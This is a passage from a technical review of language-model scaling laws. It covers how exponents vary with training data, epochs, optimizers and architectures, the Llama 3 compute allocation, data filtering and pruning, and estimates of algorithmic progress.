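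| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 2.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| SlimPajama (mixed sources) | 2.01 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| SmolLM Corpus (mixed sources) | 1.55 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| ProofPile 2 (mathematics) | 1.33 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| StarCoder (code) | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

The floor varies by a factor of 2.5, while β hardly changes. The allocation exponent is 0.50 for all four general datasets. It is lower for mathematics and code under the Chinchilla formula, but for code the choice of formula changes it by 0.06, more than the choice of dataset does in either column. The loss-compute exponent f, calculated from α and β, lies between 0.21 and 0.24. The refit of DeepMind's runs gave 0.178, so f differed between laboratories about as much as it did between web pages and code.

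Brandfonbrener and colleagues also paired models that had the same size and number of training tokens but different training data. The loss of one predicted the loss of the other through a shifted power law:

L₁ = K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ and L₁ are the two models' losses, each on its own kind of text, and E₀ and E₁ are the floors. The fitted constants are K and κ. If κ is 1, the two datasets have the same exponents and K changes only the coefficients. Across all pairs, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and K from 0.55 to 1.72. The relation also predicted the losses of six models with 3.3 billion parameters, trained with 20 times the compute of the largest runs in the fit.

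FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. Filtering lowered the curve by about 0.2 nats and left its shape almost unchanged, with κ at 1.00 and K at 1.01 for this pair.

If the relation were exact, the best model size for a given compute budget would not depend on the data. L₁ always rises when L₀ rises, so the size with the lowest loss on one dataset would also have the lowest loss on the other. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this a strong conclusion and leave open how generally it holds.

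The relation also saves compute. A developer who has already trained 88 models on one dataset needs to train only eight on a new dataset to get a law almost as good as one fitted to 88 new models. For one of the six datasets, a law fitted to the eight runs alone explained 45% of the variation in loss, while the law translated from the first dataset explained 98.6%.

### Losses on different texts

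Each floor in the table describes a model's loss on text like its own training text, so the floors can't be used to rank the datasets. StarCoder has the lowest floor, but code is easier to predict than prose. To compare the training sets, researchers have to test all the models on the same text. Brandfonbrener and colleagues did this with HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, and the order changed. The models trained on StarCoder had the highest estimated floor, at 2.48 nats, against 2.12 for FineWeb-Edu and 2.08 for FineWeb. FineWeb-Edu's floor had been 0.2 nats lower than FineWeb's when each was measured on its own text.

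Reporting loss in bits per byte removes the effect of the vocabulary but not the effect of the kind of text, since a byte of code is still easier to predict than a byte of prose. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found a lower loss for code than for ordinary language, each measured on its own validation text, and suggested that code has lower entropy. That is a reasonable inference about the texts, but we can't use it to tell which model has learned more.

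### Llama 3 and later refits

In 2024 Meta fitted its own allocation law before training its largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes isoFLOP curves at budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, with models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters. The best number of training tokens grew as C^0.53, so the best model size grew as about C^0.47. For a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Meta predicted an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter.

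The predicted ratio is twice the usual 20 tokens per parameter, but Meta's budget was 3,800 times the largest in the experiments. Working back from the prediction with an exponent of 0.53 gives a ratio of about 25 at 10²² FLOP, so most of the difference from 20 comes from the extrapolation. The paper's rounded constants also don't reproduce the predicted token count. They give D = 0.29 × C^0.53, or about 10.5 trillion tokens at Meta's budget, and rounding explains only part of the difference. The isoFLOP curves became flatter around their lowest points as compute grew, which made the exact choice of model size less important, and Meta chose 405 billion parameters.

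The vocabulary can also change the token ratio. Llama 3's tokens average 3.94 characters of English, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) found that the best number of bytes per parameter stays roughly constant as token length changes, so 20 Llama 2 tokens per parameter correspond to 16 Llama 3 tokens. Longer tokens should therefore lower the ratio, so they do not explain why Meta's ratio was above 20.

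Later refits disagree more. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two collections of web text. The ratio showed no clear trend as compute grew and was about the same for every method of selecting the text. Luo and colleagues trained 117 models of up to 3.8 billion parameters on code, and their fitted constants give an allocation exponent of only 0.38. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits the Chinchilla formula to models trained on chess, and *Neurograf v1* (2026) does an isoFLOP analysis of models trained mainly on Romanian.

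| Training data | Allocation exponent *a* | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's data for Llama 3 | 0.47 | 41 at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Web text, several selection methods | About 0.50 | 10 to 12 |
| Code | 0.38 | Near 150 at 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Chess | 0.63 | Above 20, falling with compute |
| Mainly Romanian | Below 0.50 | Rising with compute |

Luo and colleagues tested their ratio directly by training three models at 5.36 × 10²¹ FLOP. The loss was 0.2568 with 20 tokens per parameter, 0.2538 with 150 and 0.2585 with 424. The loss at 150 was the lowest, but only 1.2% below the loss under the rule of 20. The Chinchilla formula had predicted losses 1.7% to 3.5% too high, so its errors were larger than that 1.2% gap.

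This is good evidence that 20 tokens per parameter was too low in their setup, but weaker evidence that code in general needs more data, because Hoffmann and colleagues had found an exponent of 0.53 for code and Brandfonbrener and colleagues found 0.45 or 0.51, depending on the formula. The three groups' exponents for code therefore ranged from 0.38 to 0.53, a wider range than a single group found across six kinds of text. One difference between the studies is that Luo and colleagues trained on public code and measured the loss on a company's internal code.

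Chess is the clearest case of an exponent changing with the data. Its β was 0.68, while its α of 0.40 was close to the values for language. The paper calls this β more than twice the value for language, but that comparison uses the 2022 estimate of 0.28, and 0.68 is a little less than twice the refitted value of 0.366. Because β is larger than α, extra compute should go mostly into larger models, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters nearly halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

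In the Romanian result, by contrast, the best model size grew more slowly than C^0.5. But the optima at the highest budgets fell below the fitted line, so the exponent may still have been changing. *Neurograf v1* presents the result as a property of its models, text and training setup, and leaves open whether it holds for Romanian in general.

### Adding data quality to the formula

Instead of refitting every constant for each dataset, researchers could add a measure of quality to the formula. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, proposed

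L = E + A / N^α + B / (D^β × Q^γ)

where Q is 1 for clean data and falls towards zero as the data get worse. Q appears only in the data term, so lower quality acts like a smaller dataset and leaves the floor and the size term alone.

To test this, the researchers took 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of clean text from C4 and damaged between 0% and 50% of the documents by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones. They defined Q as the share of documents left untouched, so it ranged from 1 down to 0.5. They ran each combination three times, for 63 runs in total. They did another 63 runs on English-to-German translation, where they blanked out half the tokens in the damaged examples.

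The fits gave β = 0.40 and γ = 0.40 for language modelling, and β = 0.25 and γ = 0.17 for translation. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude from the low values of γ that the amount of useful data falls more slowly than quality does. But γ describes the effect on the loss. To express it as an amount of data, it has to be divided by β:

D^β × Q^γ = (D × Q^(γ/β))^β

For translation, γ/β is about 0.7, which supports their conclusion. For language modelling it is 1.0, so the effective number of tokens is D × Q, the number in the undamaged documents. The model did about as well as it would have without the damaged documents, even though half the tokens in those documents were intact.

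The researchers tested the law by measuring the trained models' losses on other, unseen text and fitting the constants again. β stayed at about 0.39, γ fell from 0.40 to 0.34, and the floor rose from 3.44 to 4.54. An equation of the same form fits the new losses, but refitting it does not show that the original constants could have predicted them. Each task also used only one model size, so the fitted floor includes the size term, and the experiments did not test whether quality matters equally to small and large models.

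Filtering probably does not keep its advantage as compute grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text and on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the tokens. They trained each model for many passes over its data and tested them all on the same three collections of text. With little compute, the unfiltered text was the worst choice, but for models with 330 million parameters or more it eventually beat all five filtered versions. For a model with 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of catching up with four of them.

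They then added documents with the words in random order. These hurt the smallest model but, with enough training, helped the 330-million-parameter model in every run except the one with the most shuffled text, which had not caught up when training stopped. A single Q for each dataset cannot describe this, because the value of the same document depends on the size of the model and how long it trains. The comparison also favours unfiltered text because the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so models trained on that version went through the same text many times. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for the full 240-trillion-token collection they sampled, leaving the text unfiltered could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ FLOP, tens of thousands of times Llama 3's budget.

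### Pruning and the power law

When a filter lowers the coefficient or the floor, the error still follows a power law. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, argued that better selection could make the error fall faster than a power law. In a large random dataset, each new example mostly repeats what the model has already learned. If developers could rank examples by how much a model learns from them and keep only the best, the error might fall exponentially with the number kept.

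They first worked this out for a perceptron, a very simple model that sorts examples into two groups. With random examples, its error falls in proportion to 1/P, where P is the number of examples. Keeping a fixed share of the hardest examples makes the error fall faster at first, but then it falls as 1/P again. To keep beating the power law, developers have to discard a larger share as the original dataset grows. When the original dataset is small, keeping the hardest examples does harm, and it is better to keep the easiest.

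The ranking also has to be very accurate. In the theory, a second perceptron ranks the examples, and the angle between its dividing line and the true one measures how inaccurate the ranking is. With an angle of 10 degrees, discarding more than 76% of a very large dataset brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 54%. Beyond that limit, the error follows a power law again.

Experiments on image classifiers matched the main predictions. On three image collections, including ImageNet, the error fell faster than a power law as the number of kept images grew. But most ranking methods did poorly on ImageNet, and even the best could remove only about a fifth of the images without hurting performance. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example fail when they keep 30% or less of the data, the range where pruning would have to work to beat the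 power law.

There appears to be no comparable result for language model pretraining. Sorscher and colleagues suggested large text collections as a future use. The comparison of FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu fits their prediction that a fixed filter leaves the exponent unchanged, but the support is weak because it compares losses on two different texts. Pruning would also require a lot of text, because the original collection has to grow faster than the part that developers keep.

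### When the text runs out

Most scaling experiments use each token once. A developer who has run out of new text can pass through the same text again, and each pass is called an epoch. The number of tokens processed then no longer measures how much text the model has seen. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, therefore replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of tokens:

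D_eff = U + hU × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/h))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs and h is a constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. The formula adjusts the number of parameters in a similar way. The more than 400 training runs included models of up to 8.7 billion parameters, and the fit gave h ≈ 15.

D_eff equals U after one epoch, 3.7U after four and 10.5U after 16, and it never exceeds 16U. The first few repeats therefore help almost as much as new data. The largest model, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion.

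Because h is a single number, the formula gives repeated text the same value for every model. Chai and Xiong tested this in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) with models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. For each size, they measured how the loss falls with fresh text, then found how many fresh tokens would have given the same loss as a run with repeated text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. After eight epochs, the average repeated token was worth about 0.65 fresh ones in runs with 300 training tokens per parameter, but zero or less in runs with five tokens per parameter. The formula with h = 15 gives 0.80 in both cases.

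They found that repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about

R = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs. This gives between five and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and between ten and eleven at 300.

The effective-data formula also cannot describe repetition that does harm. Since D_eff is never smaller than U, extra epochs can never raise the predicted loss. About a quarter of the repeated runs for which Chai and Xiong had a comparison ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen such failures too and wrote that their formula does not model them. Chai and Xiong kept the ordinary D and added a penalty that grows with

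z = (R − 1) × N / U

which is the number of extra epochs divided by the unique tokens per parameter. This version had a typical error of 3%, compared with 13% for the effective-data version.

The penalty depends on N, U and R together, so the loss can't be split into separate terms for model size and data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different formula. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) keeps effective data but lets the value of a repeated token depend on model size and the token ratio. Redefining D with one constant is therefore a good approximation for a few epochs but a poor one for many epochs of a small dataset.

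Some apparent disagreements about large models arise because studies hold different things fixed. On a fixed dataset, a larger model has fewer unique tokens per parameter, so z is higher and repetition does more harm. Chai and Xiong found the lowest loss at about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and at about four for one with 2 billion. When the dataset grew in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs barely changed.

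The studies still disagree about how to spend compute once text is scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend smaller models and more epochs than the Chinchilla formula does. They tested this at 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a model with 27% fewer parameters reached a lower loss. Chai and Xiong's fit favours slightly larger models for repeated text than for fresh text, with 16 to 24 tokens per parameter instead of 25. The earlier recommendation has the advantage of a large-scale test, while Chai and Xiong derived theirs from a fit to much smaller models.

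The fitted constants for repeated data depend on the training method as well as the dataset. With the same numbers of parameters, tokens and epochs, Chai and Xiong raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte by repeating each portion of the text several times in a row instead of spreading the repeats out. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* estimates that randomly masking part of the input, which discourages memorisation, is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

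### The same model on other texts

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also used their shifted power law to relate one model's losses on two kinds of text. As a model trained on FineWeb improves on web pages, its loss on code falls too, but by less and less. They estimated that even with unlimited scale, the loss of a model trained on one dataset would often stay well above the loss reachable by training on the other.

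In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) asked what determines this relation. They collected over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training, and compared models that differed in one respect at a time. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from the Pile moved it slightly. Changing the vocabulary had a minor effect, and changing the model size, the optimizer or the length of text the model reads at once had almost none. Switching from a Transformer to Mamba, a quite different design, also made little difference. One group of published models was off the curve for its data, possibly because they used a single table for both the embeddings and the last layer.

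If two models have trained on the same data and reached the same loss, they should have similar losses on other texts, whatever their design. *Small-Scale Experiments* found the same pattern across a wide range of tasks, even with randomly chosen designs, as long as the mix of training data stayed fixed. Design still matters because a better design can reach a given loss with less compute, and ordinary scaling laws describe this relation between compute and loss. But the training data determine what that loss implies for performance on other texts and tasks, so a developer who changes the data cannot assume that a lower training loss means a better model.

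### Small models trained past the optimum

The best token ratio does not account for the cost of running the finished model. Because smaller models cost less to run, the current trend, according to Mohri and colleagues, is to train on more tokens than the Chinchilla optimum.

Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, a model with 35 billion parameters needs about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter, to match the predicted loss of a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Halving the parameter count raises the size term by about 0.022 nats, so the additional data has to lower the data term by the same amount. Training the smaller model takes 30% more compute, but generating each token takes half as much. Its total compute, including training, becomes lower after it has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens in use.

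The formula and its five constants stay the same, but the developer uses them to minimise the combined cost of training and use instead of minimising the loss for a fixed training budget. According to *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), Sardana and colleagues showed in 2024 that heavy use favours smaller models trained for longer, and Gadre and colleagues found that scaling laws still predict the losses of models trained this way.

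The token ratio of a released model is therefore poor evidence of the best ratio for its data. Luo and colleagues note that released code models have much higher ratios than the best ratios under the laws for ordinary language. Their controlled runs support a high ratio for code, but the released models could have high ratios even if code and prose scaled identically, because programmers want fast completions, which favors small models trained on many tokens.

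## 2025 and 2026: do better training methods lower the curve or steepen it?

A better training method can lower the curve of a scaling law by reducing the coefficient, or steepen it by raising the exponent. Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that every improvement they tried changed only the coefficient, and this became the usual expectation. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested that expectation on optimizers, training schedules and network designs, and their results disagree.

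### What each kind of improvement is worth

Suppose the reducible loss of an existing method falls as C^(−0.155), the rate that follows from the 2022 Chinchilla constants. If this old method has coefficient K and exponent f, a new one has K′ and f′, and both have the same floor, the compute multiplier (how many times more compute the old method needs for the same loss) is

multiplier = (K / K′)^(1/f) × C^((f′ − f)/f)

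where C is the new method's compute as a multiple of the starting amount. The first factor is the same at every scale. The second grows with compute if f′ is larger than f.

| Compute | Multiplier, coefficient 10% lower | Multiplier, exponent raised to 0.165 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000× | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000× | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The steeper method overtakes the one with the lower coefficient only after compute has grown about 38,000-fold. Most experiments cover a much smaller range, so the two are hard to tell apart. If the reducible loss starts at 1 nat and compute grows a hundredfold, the steeper curve ends only 0.022 nats below the old one. A curve with the old exponent and a slightly lower coefficient would differ from the steeper one by at most 0.023 nats at the start and 0.011 at the end. Random variation between runs is about as large as these gaps, and poor tuning can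 easily raise the loss by as much.

### One set of exponents for five optimizers

*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW, the standard optimizer, with the newer Muon, Scion, Shampoo and SOAP. AdamW scales the update to each parameter separately, while the other four account for how parameters in the same weight matrix relate to one another. The researchers trained two families of models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using 30 to 200 tokens per parameter.

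They first fitted the Chinchilla formula to each optimizer separately. The last column below gives the loss-compute exponent f calculated from α and β.

| Optimizer | Floor E | α | β | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.11 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Muon | 1.90 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Scion | 1.80 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Shampoo | 2.00 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| SOAP | 2.00 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

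In the table's fits, AdamW has the steepest curve and the highest floor. But the models were all trained on the same text, so their floors should be equal if the floor measures how unpredictable the text is. The differences in the table probably reflect the usual trade-off between floor and slope in curve fitting more than any real difference between optimizers.

To check the fits, Volkova and colleagues left out one run at a time and refitted the formula. AdamW's coefficient A was 4,966, with a standard deviation of 4,612 across the refits. A and α changed together, which kept A / N^α almost constant, and B and β did the same. The exponents seem more stable, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.05 for α and 0.03 to 0.08 for β. But these standard deviations understate the uncertainty, because any two refits share nearly all their runs. With about two dozen runs per optimizer, the usual statistical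 correction makes the errors about five times larger, so most of the differences in the table fall within the error.

The researchers therefore proposed a formula in which all the optimizers share the same five constants:

L = A / (ρ_N × N)^α + B / (ρ_D × D)^β + E

They fitted A, B, α, β and E to the AdamW runs and held them fixed. For each other optimizer, they then fitted only ρ_N and ρ_D. A ρ_D of 2 means the optimizer gets as much from each token as AdamW does from two. If developers divide compute optimally, the compute multiplier is ρ_N × ρ_D, because a run with N parameters and D tokens reaches the same loss as an AdamW run with ρ_N × N parameters and ρ_D × D tokens.

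In both model families, ρ_N stayed between 0.95 and 1.02, so the newer optimizers mainly made better use of data. Muon's ρ_D was 2.08 in one family and 1.41 in the other, which gives compute multipliers of about 2.0 and 1.4. These figures ignore the extra time some optimizers need for each update. When the researchers replaced tokens with training time in the formula, SOAP's advantage in the first family fell from 2.57 to 1.44.

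For the main test, they fitted both versions to models with fewer than 1 billion parameters and used them to predict the losses of the 1.5-billion-parameter models. The shared exponents more than halved the mean squared error for every optimizer. On the runs used for fitting, however, the shared formula had larger errors than the separate fits, more than 15 times as large in one model family.

A formula with fewer constants can predict better even when it is slightly wrong, because it is less likely to fit noise. The test is a good reason to share exponents when forecasting from a few dozen runs, but it does not show that the true exponents are equal. In the simplified mathematical model that Volkova and colleagues use to justify their formula, a faster optimizer has a larger exponent. They have to assume a further conversion between theoretical and measured losses to turn that difference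 into a multiplier on D.

### Optimizer gains that grow or shrink with scale

AdamW bases each update on an average of recent gradients. With common settings, the average covers about the last ten updates, however long the run has lasted. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* introduces ADANA, an optimizer whose average covers roughly the last eighth of the run so far. After t updates, ADANA gives this average a weight of (1 + t)^(1 − κ), where κ is a constant that limits how much noise the longer average adds.

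With its κ setting at 0.85, ADANA's advantage over AdamW grew with model size and reached a compute multiplier of about 1.4. At κ = 0.8 or below, the advantage shrank as models grew.

The tuning leaves some doubt about the rise. The researchers searched for the best learning rates in models of up to 664 million parameters, then used a fitted rule to set the rates for the two largest models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion. If that rule suited AdamW less well than ADANA, that alone would have widened the gap. Batch size also matters. With batches eight times larger, ADANA did badly on small models, partly because the smallest run had only 1,743 updates, and then improved steadily with scale. A method that performs badly in short runs can therefore appear to have a better exponent, just as the long warmup in the 2020 experiments distorted the estimate of the best model size.

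In the same experiments, Muon beat AdamW at small sizes, but its lead narrowed as the models grew. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) cites similar results from Wen and colleagues, whose multiplier for Muon fell from about 1.4 at 100 million parameters to 1.1 at 1.2 billion. It also cites a study in which researchers kept the multiplier at about 1.4 up to 1.4 billion parameters by carefully adjusting the settings at each size. The trend may therefore depend on how researchers tune each optimizer as models grow.

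Ramani and Jain found a large change in the exponent, but in a toy model. Its first layer has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The input data vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, following a power law. Ordinary gradient descent learns the high-variance directions quickly and the others slowly. A preconditioned optimizer rescales its updates to learn the directions at more similar rates.

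For data with a spectrum like that of language, loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.12 under gradient descent and 0.31 under the strongest form of preconditioning. The stand-ins for AdamW and Muon, the more relevant comparison for language models, had exponents of 0.16 and 0.31.

All the iterative optimizers ran for 2,000 steps at every model size. At the largest size, gradient descent ended with a loss 86% above the best possible. The toy problem has a single best solution, which every optimizer would approach if it ran for long enough, so much of the difference in slope comes from the fixed number of steps. Developers normally train larger language models for longer. Ramani and Jain acknowledge that the limited budget explains part of the gap, and think the effect may weaken or disappear in large language models.

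### From LSTMs to Transformers

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, a recurrent network widely used for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. They trained a modern Transformer, an older-style one without four later improvements, and an LSTM, all with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The exponents for reducible loss were 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the older-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

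Because the fitted exponents differ (0.093 and 0.067), the Transformer's compute multiplier over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in compute. According to the fits, the LSTM needs about 8 times the Transformer's compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times to reach 4.4. The 29-fold figure is partly an extrapolation, since the LSTM would need almost 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach that loss, well beyond the measured range.

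The LSTM may have performed better with a different training setup. During training, its gradients reached back only 32 tokens, while the Transformer could learn from up to 128. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design and found that a second LSTM layer made the results worse, but they acknowledge that a more thorough search might narrow the gap.

They treat the two Transformers as having the same exponent, but the fitted exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 imply a multiplier that grows by about 11% with every tenfold increase in compute. From 10¹⁷ FLOP to the budgets of 2023, it would grow by a factor of about 1.7.

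### Growing a model during training

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, argue that a network cannot use all its depth early in training, so training at full depth from the start wastes compute. They divide a Transformer's layers into a first, middle and last group. Training begins with two copies of the middle group, one after the other. They duplicate both copies between half and four fifths of the way through training, then train all four until the end. They also add a boundary operator, which rescales the signal between groups and mixes the first group's output back in.

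The standard Transformer had an exponent of 0.1113 and the growing model had 0.1168. The growing model's compute multiplier rose from 1.30 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.55 at 10²⁰. Adding only the boundary operator to a standard Transformer gave a multiplier that rose from 1.12 to 1.25. Making a standard Transformer deeper gave a multiplier of about 1.08 at every scale, so it changed only the coefficient.

These multipliers are better evidence than the exponents because they compare the compute that measured runs needed to reach the same loss, so they don't depend on the floor. The advantage widened over this range. Attributing the widening to the exponent requires assuming that both designs have the same floor.

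Tuning could still affect the measured slopes. When Chen and colleagues trained the model with the boundary operator using the standard Transformer's settings, its loss at one size rose by only 0.008 nats, but across the full range of sizes its advantage became constant instead of growing. They then tuned every design separately, which makes their comparison one of the most careful available. However, all their runs used the same batch size, and Porian and colleagues had shown that small models do better with smaller batches. If some designs tolerate large batches better than others, that could account for some of the difference in slope.

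To test the law at a larger scale, the researchers trained a growing model that ended with 7.4 billion parameters, using 1.23 × 10²¹ FLOP, eight times the largest budget in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 nats below the forecast. They did not train a standard Transformer at this scale, so the estimated multiplier of 1.8 compares a real model with an extrapolated curve. The same fits give a multiplier of 1.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The difference between the two multipliers corresponds to only about 1.2% of the reducible loss, which is less than the error in the forecast. The run supports the forecast for the growing model but does not confirm that its advantage kept increasing.

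The 7.4-billion-parameter model scored 0.387 on CORE, a collection of 22 language tests, compared with an estimated 0.385 for the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. It used about 20 times less training compute. Chen and colleagues call this comparison only indicative, because the two models trained on different data and the GPT-3 score came from a separate evaluation. According to their curves, a standard Transformer trained on the new data would need 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute as the growing model to match the GPT-3 scores. The remaining factor of five to eight therefore comes from other changes since 2020, such as better data and optimizers.

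### How well the experiments separate slope from height

The table compares the experiments behind these slopes. The compute ranges for the two optimizer studies that used language models are calculated from their model sizes and token counts.

| Study | Compute range (FLOP) | Runs | Floor | Uncertainty in the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkova and colleagues | 5 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²¹ | Over 250 | Separate for each optimizer, then shared | α varies by 0.01 to 0.05 when one run is left out |
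| *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* | 10¹⁷ to 8 × 10²⁰ | At least 6 model sizes | Fitted, shared by all optimizers | No single exponent, because each fit has two power-law terms |
| Ramani and Jain | None; model size grows 25-fold | 2,400 | None | 0.02 to 0.07 for the main comparison (95% interval) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | About 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | About a dozen sizes per design | Fixed at 1.9 | At most 0.001 (95% interval) |
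| Chen and colleagues | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | 58, in eight designs | Fitted to the standard Transformer | Below 0.001 (standard error) |

The smallest reported errors come from the studies with the narrowest ranges of compute. These errors measure how closely the points follow a line once the researchers have chosen a floor and a training recipe, but not how much a different floor or recipe would change the slope. The error for the LSTM comparison is also too small because the fit uses many points from the same training curves.

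Even so, the difference between the LSTM and the Transformer is large enough to detect. Over a tenfold range, a parallel curve would be off by about 3% of the reducible loss at each end, or roughly 0.1 nats. That is too large to be random variation, but an undertuned LSTM could explain it. For the growing model, a parallel curve would be off by about 1.3%, or 0.01 to 0.02 nats. That difference is detectable only because the researchers tuned each design carefully, and a small tuning error could remove it.

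The exponent changed by 4.9% for the growing model and by 4.5% between the older-style and modern Transformers. Chen and colleagues present their difference as a changed exponent, while Gundlach and colleagues treat a nearly equal one as no change. So the disagreement over whether architecture affects the exponent is partly about how large a difference must be to count as a change.

The evidence does not settle whether better optimizers lower the curve or steepen it. ADANA's advantage grows over more than three orders of magnitude in compute, but the fit gives each optimizer two power-law terms above the shared floor, so there is no single slope to compare. The experiments with shared exponents cover a similar range, but their formula assumes equal slopes and so cannot detect a difference.

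### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers often express progress in training methods as a single compute multiplier. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a figure that Gundlach and colleagues later set out to explain. If new methods change the scaling exponent, no single number can describe this progress, because the same methods give a larger multiplier to developers with more compute.

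Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of only about 20 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, but 3,360 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a large training budget in 2023. They break the larger factor into three that multiply together: 352 from the change from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7 from the change from Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's, and 2.6 from everything else they counted.

The large total depends on extending two lines about five orders of magnitude past the data. When the researchers changed the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The range is so wide that, although it includes the earlier estimate of 22,000, the agreement between the two methods is weak evidence for either.

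A gain can grow with scale even if no exponent in the loss formula changes. The change from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's is an example, because the penalty for using the wrong allocation exponent grows with compute. The factor of 3.7 assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice and uses the rounded 2022 constants. With the refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the same calculation gives about 2.3.

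Combining separately measured improvements is also unreliable. Gundlach and colleagues removed each of the four later improvements from a modern Transformer separately, then removed all four together. Multiplying the separate effects gave a predicted 3.55-fold gain, but the joint test showed only a 1.33-fold gain. They suggest that the parts of a modern design suit one another, so replacing one part does more harm than its share of the total gain.

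The measured rate of progress also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, which use only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs increases with compute. It does not grow when compared with ordinary Transformers, because the researchers assume that mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain.

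This affects forecasts of whether AI systems that automate AI research could keep accelerating progress without more computing hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that such forecasts often compare growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. If part of the past efficiency gain came from running older inventions on more compute, these forecasts will be too optimistic about progress when compute stays fixed.

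Davidson uses invented numbers to show how large the error might be. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, the gain appears to be 3.3. Running the 2026 methods with 10²⁵ FLOP removes the effect of the larger budget. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the resulting model, the gain is 2.5.

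The error is small when the two budgets are close. If the exponent rises from 0.155 to 0.165, tripling compute increases the multiplier by 7%. With the LSTM and Transformer exponents, the same tripling increases it by about 50%. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their methods every few months, in which case the bias would be minor for most improvements. He asks companies to publish the figures needed to check this, including how well their new methods perform at the previous year's compute.

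## 2022 to 2026: rival formulas and biased fitting methods

Most of the exponents compared so far come from the Chinchilla formula, which researchers fitted either directly or through isoFLOP curves. Three issues can change a reported exponent. The loss may change slope at some scale instead of following one power law. The terms for model size and data may combine in some way other than addition, even if each is a power law. And a fitting method can return the wrong constants even when the formula is correct.

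### Power laws with a break

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a curve made of several power laws joined smoothly. With one break, and with letters that do not clash with those used above, it is

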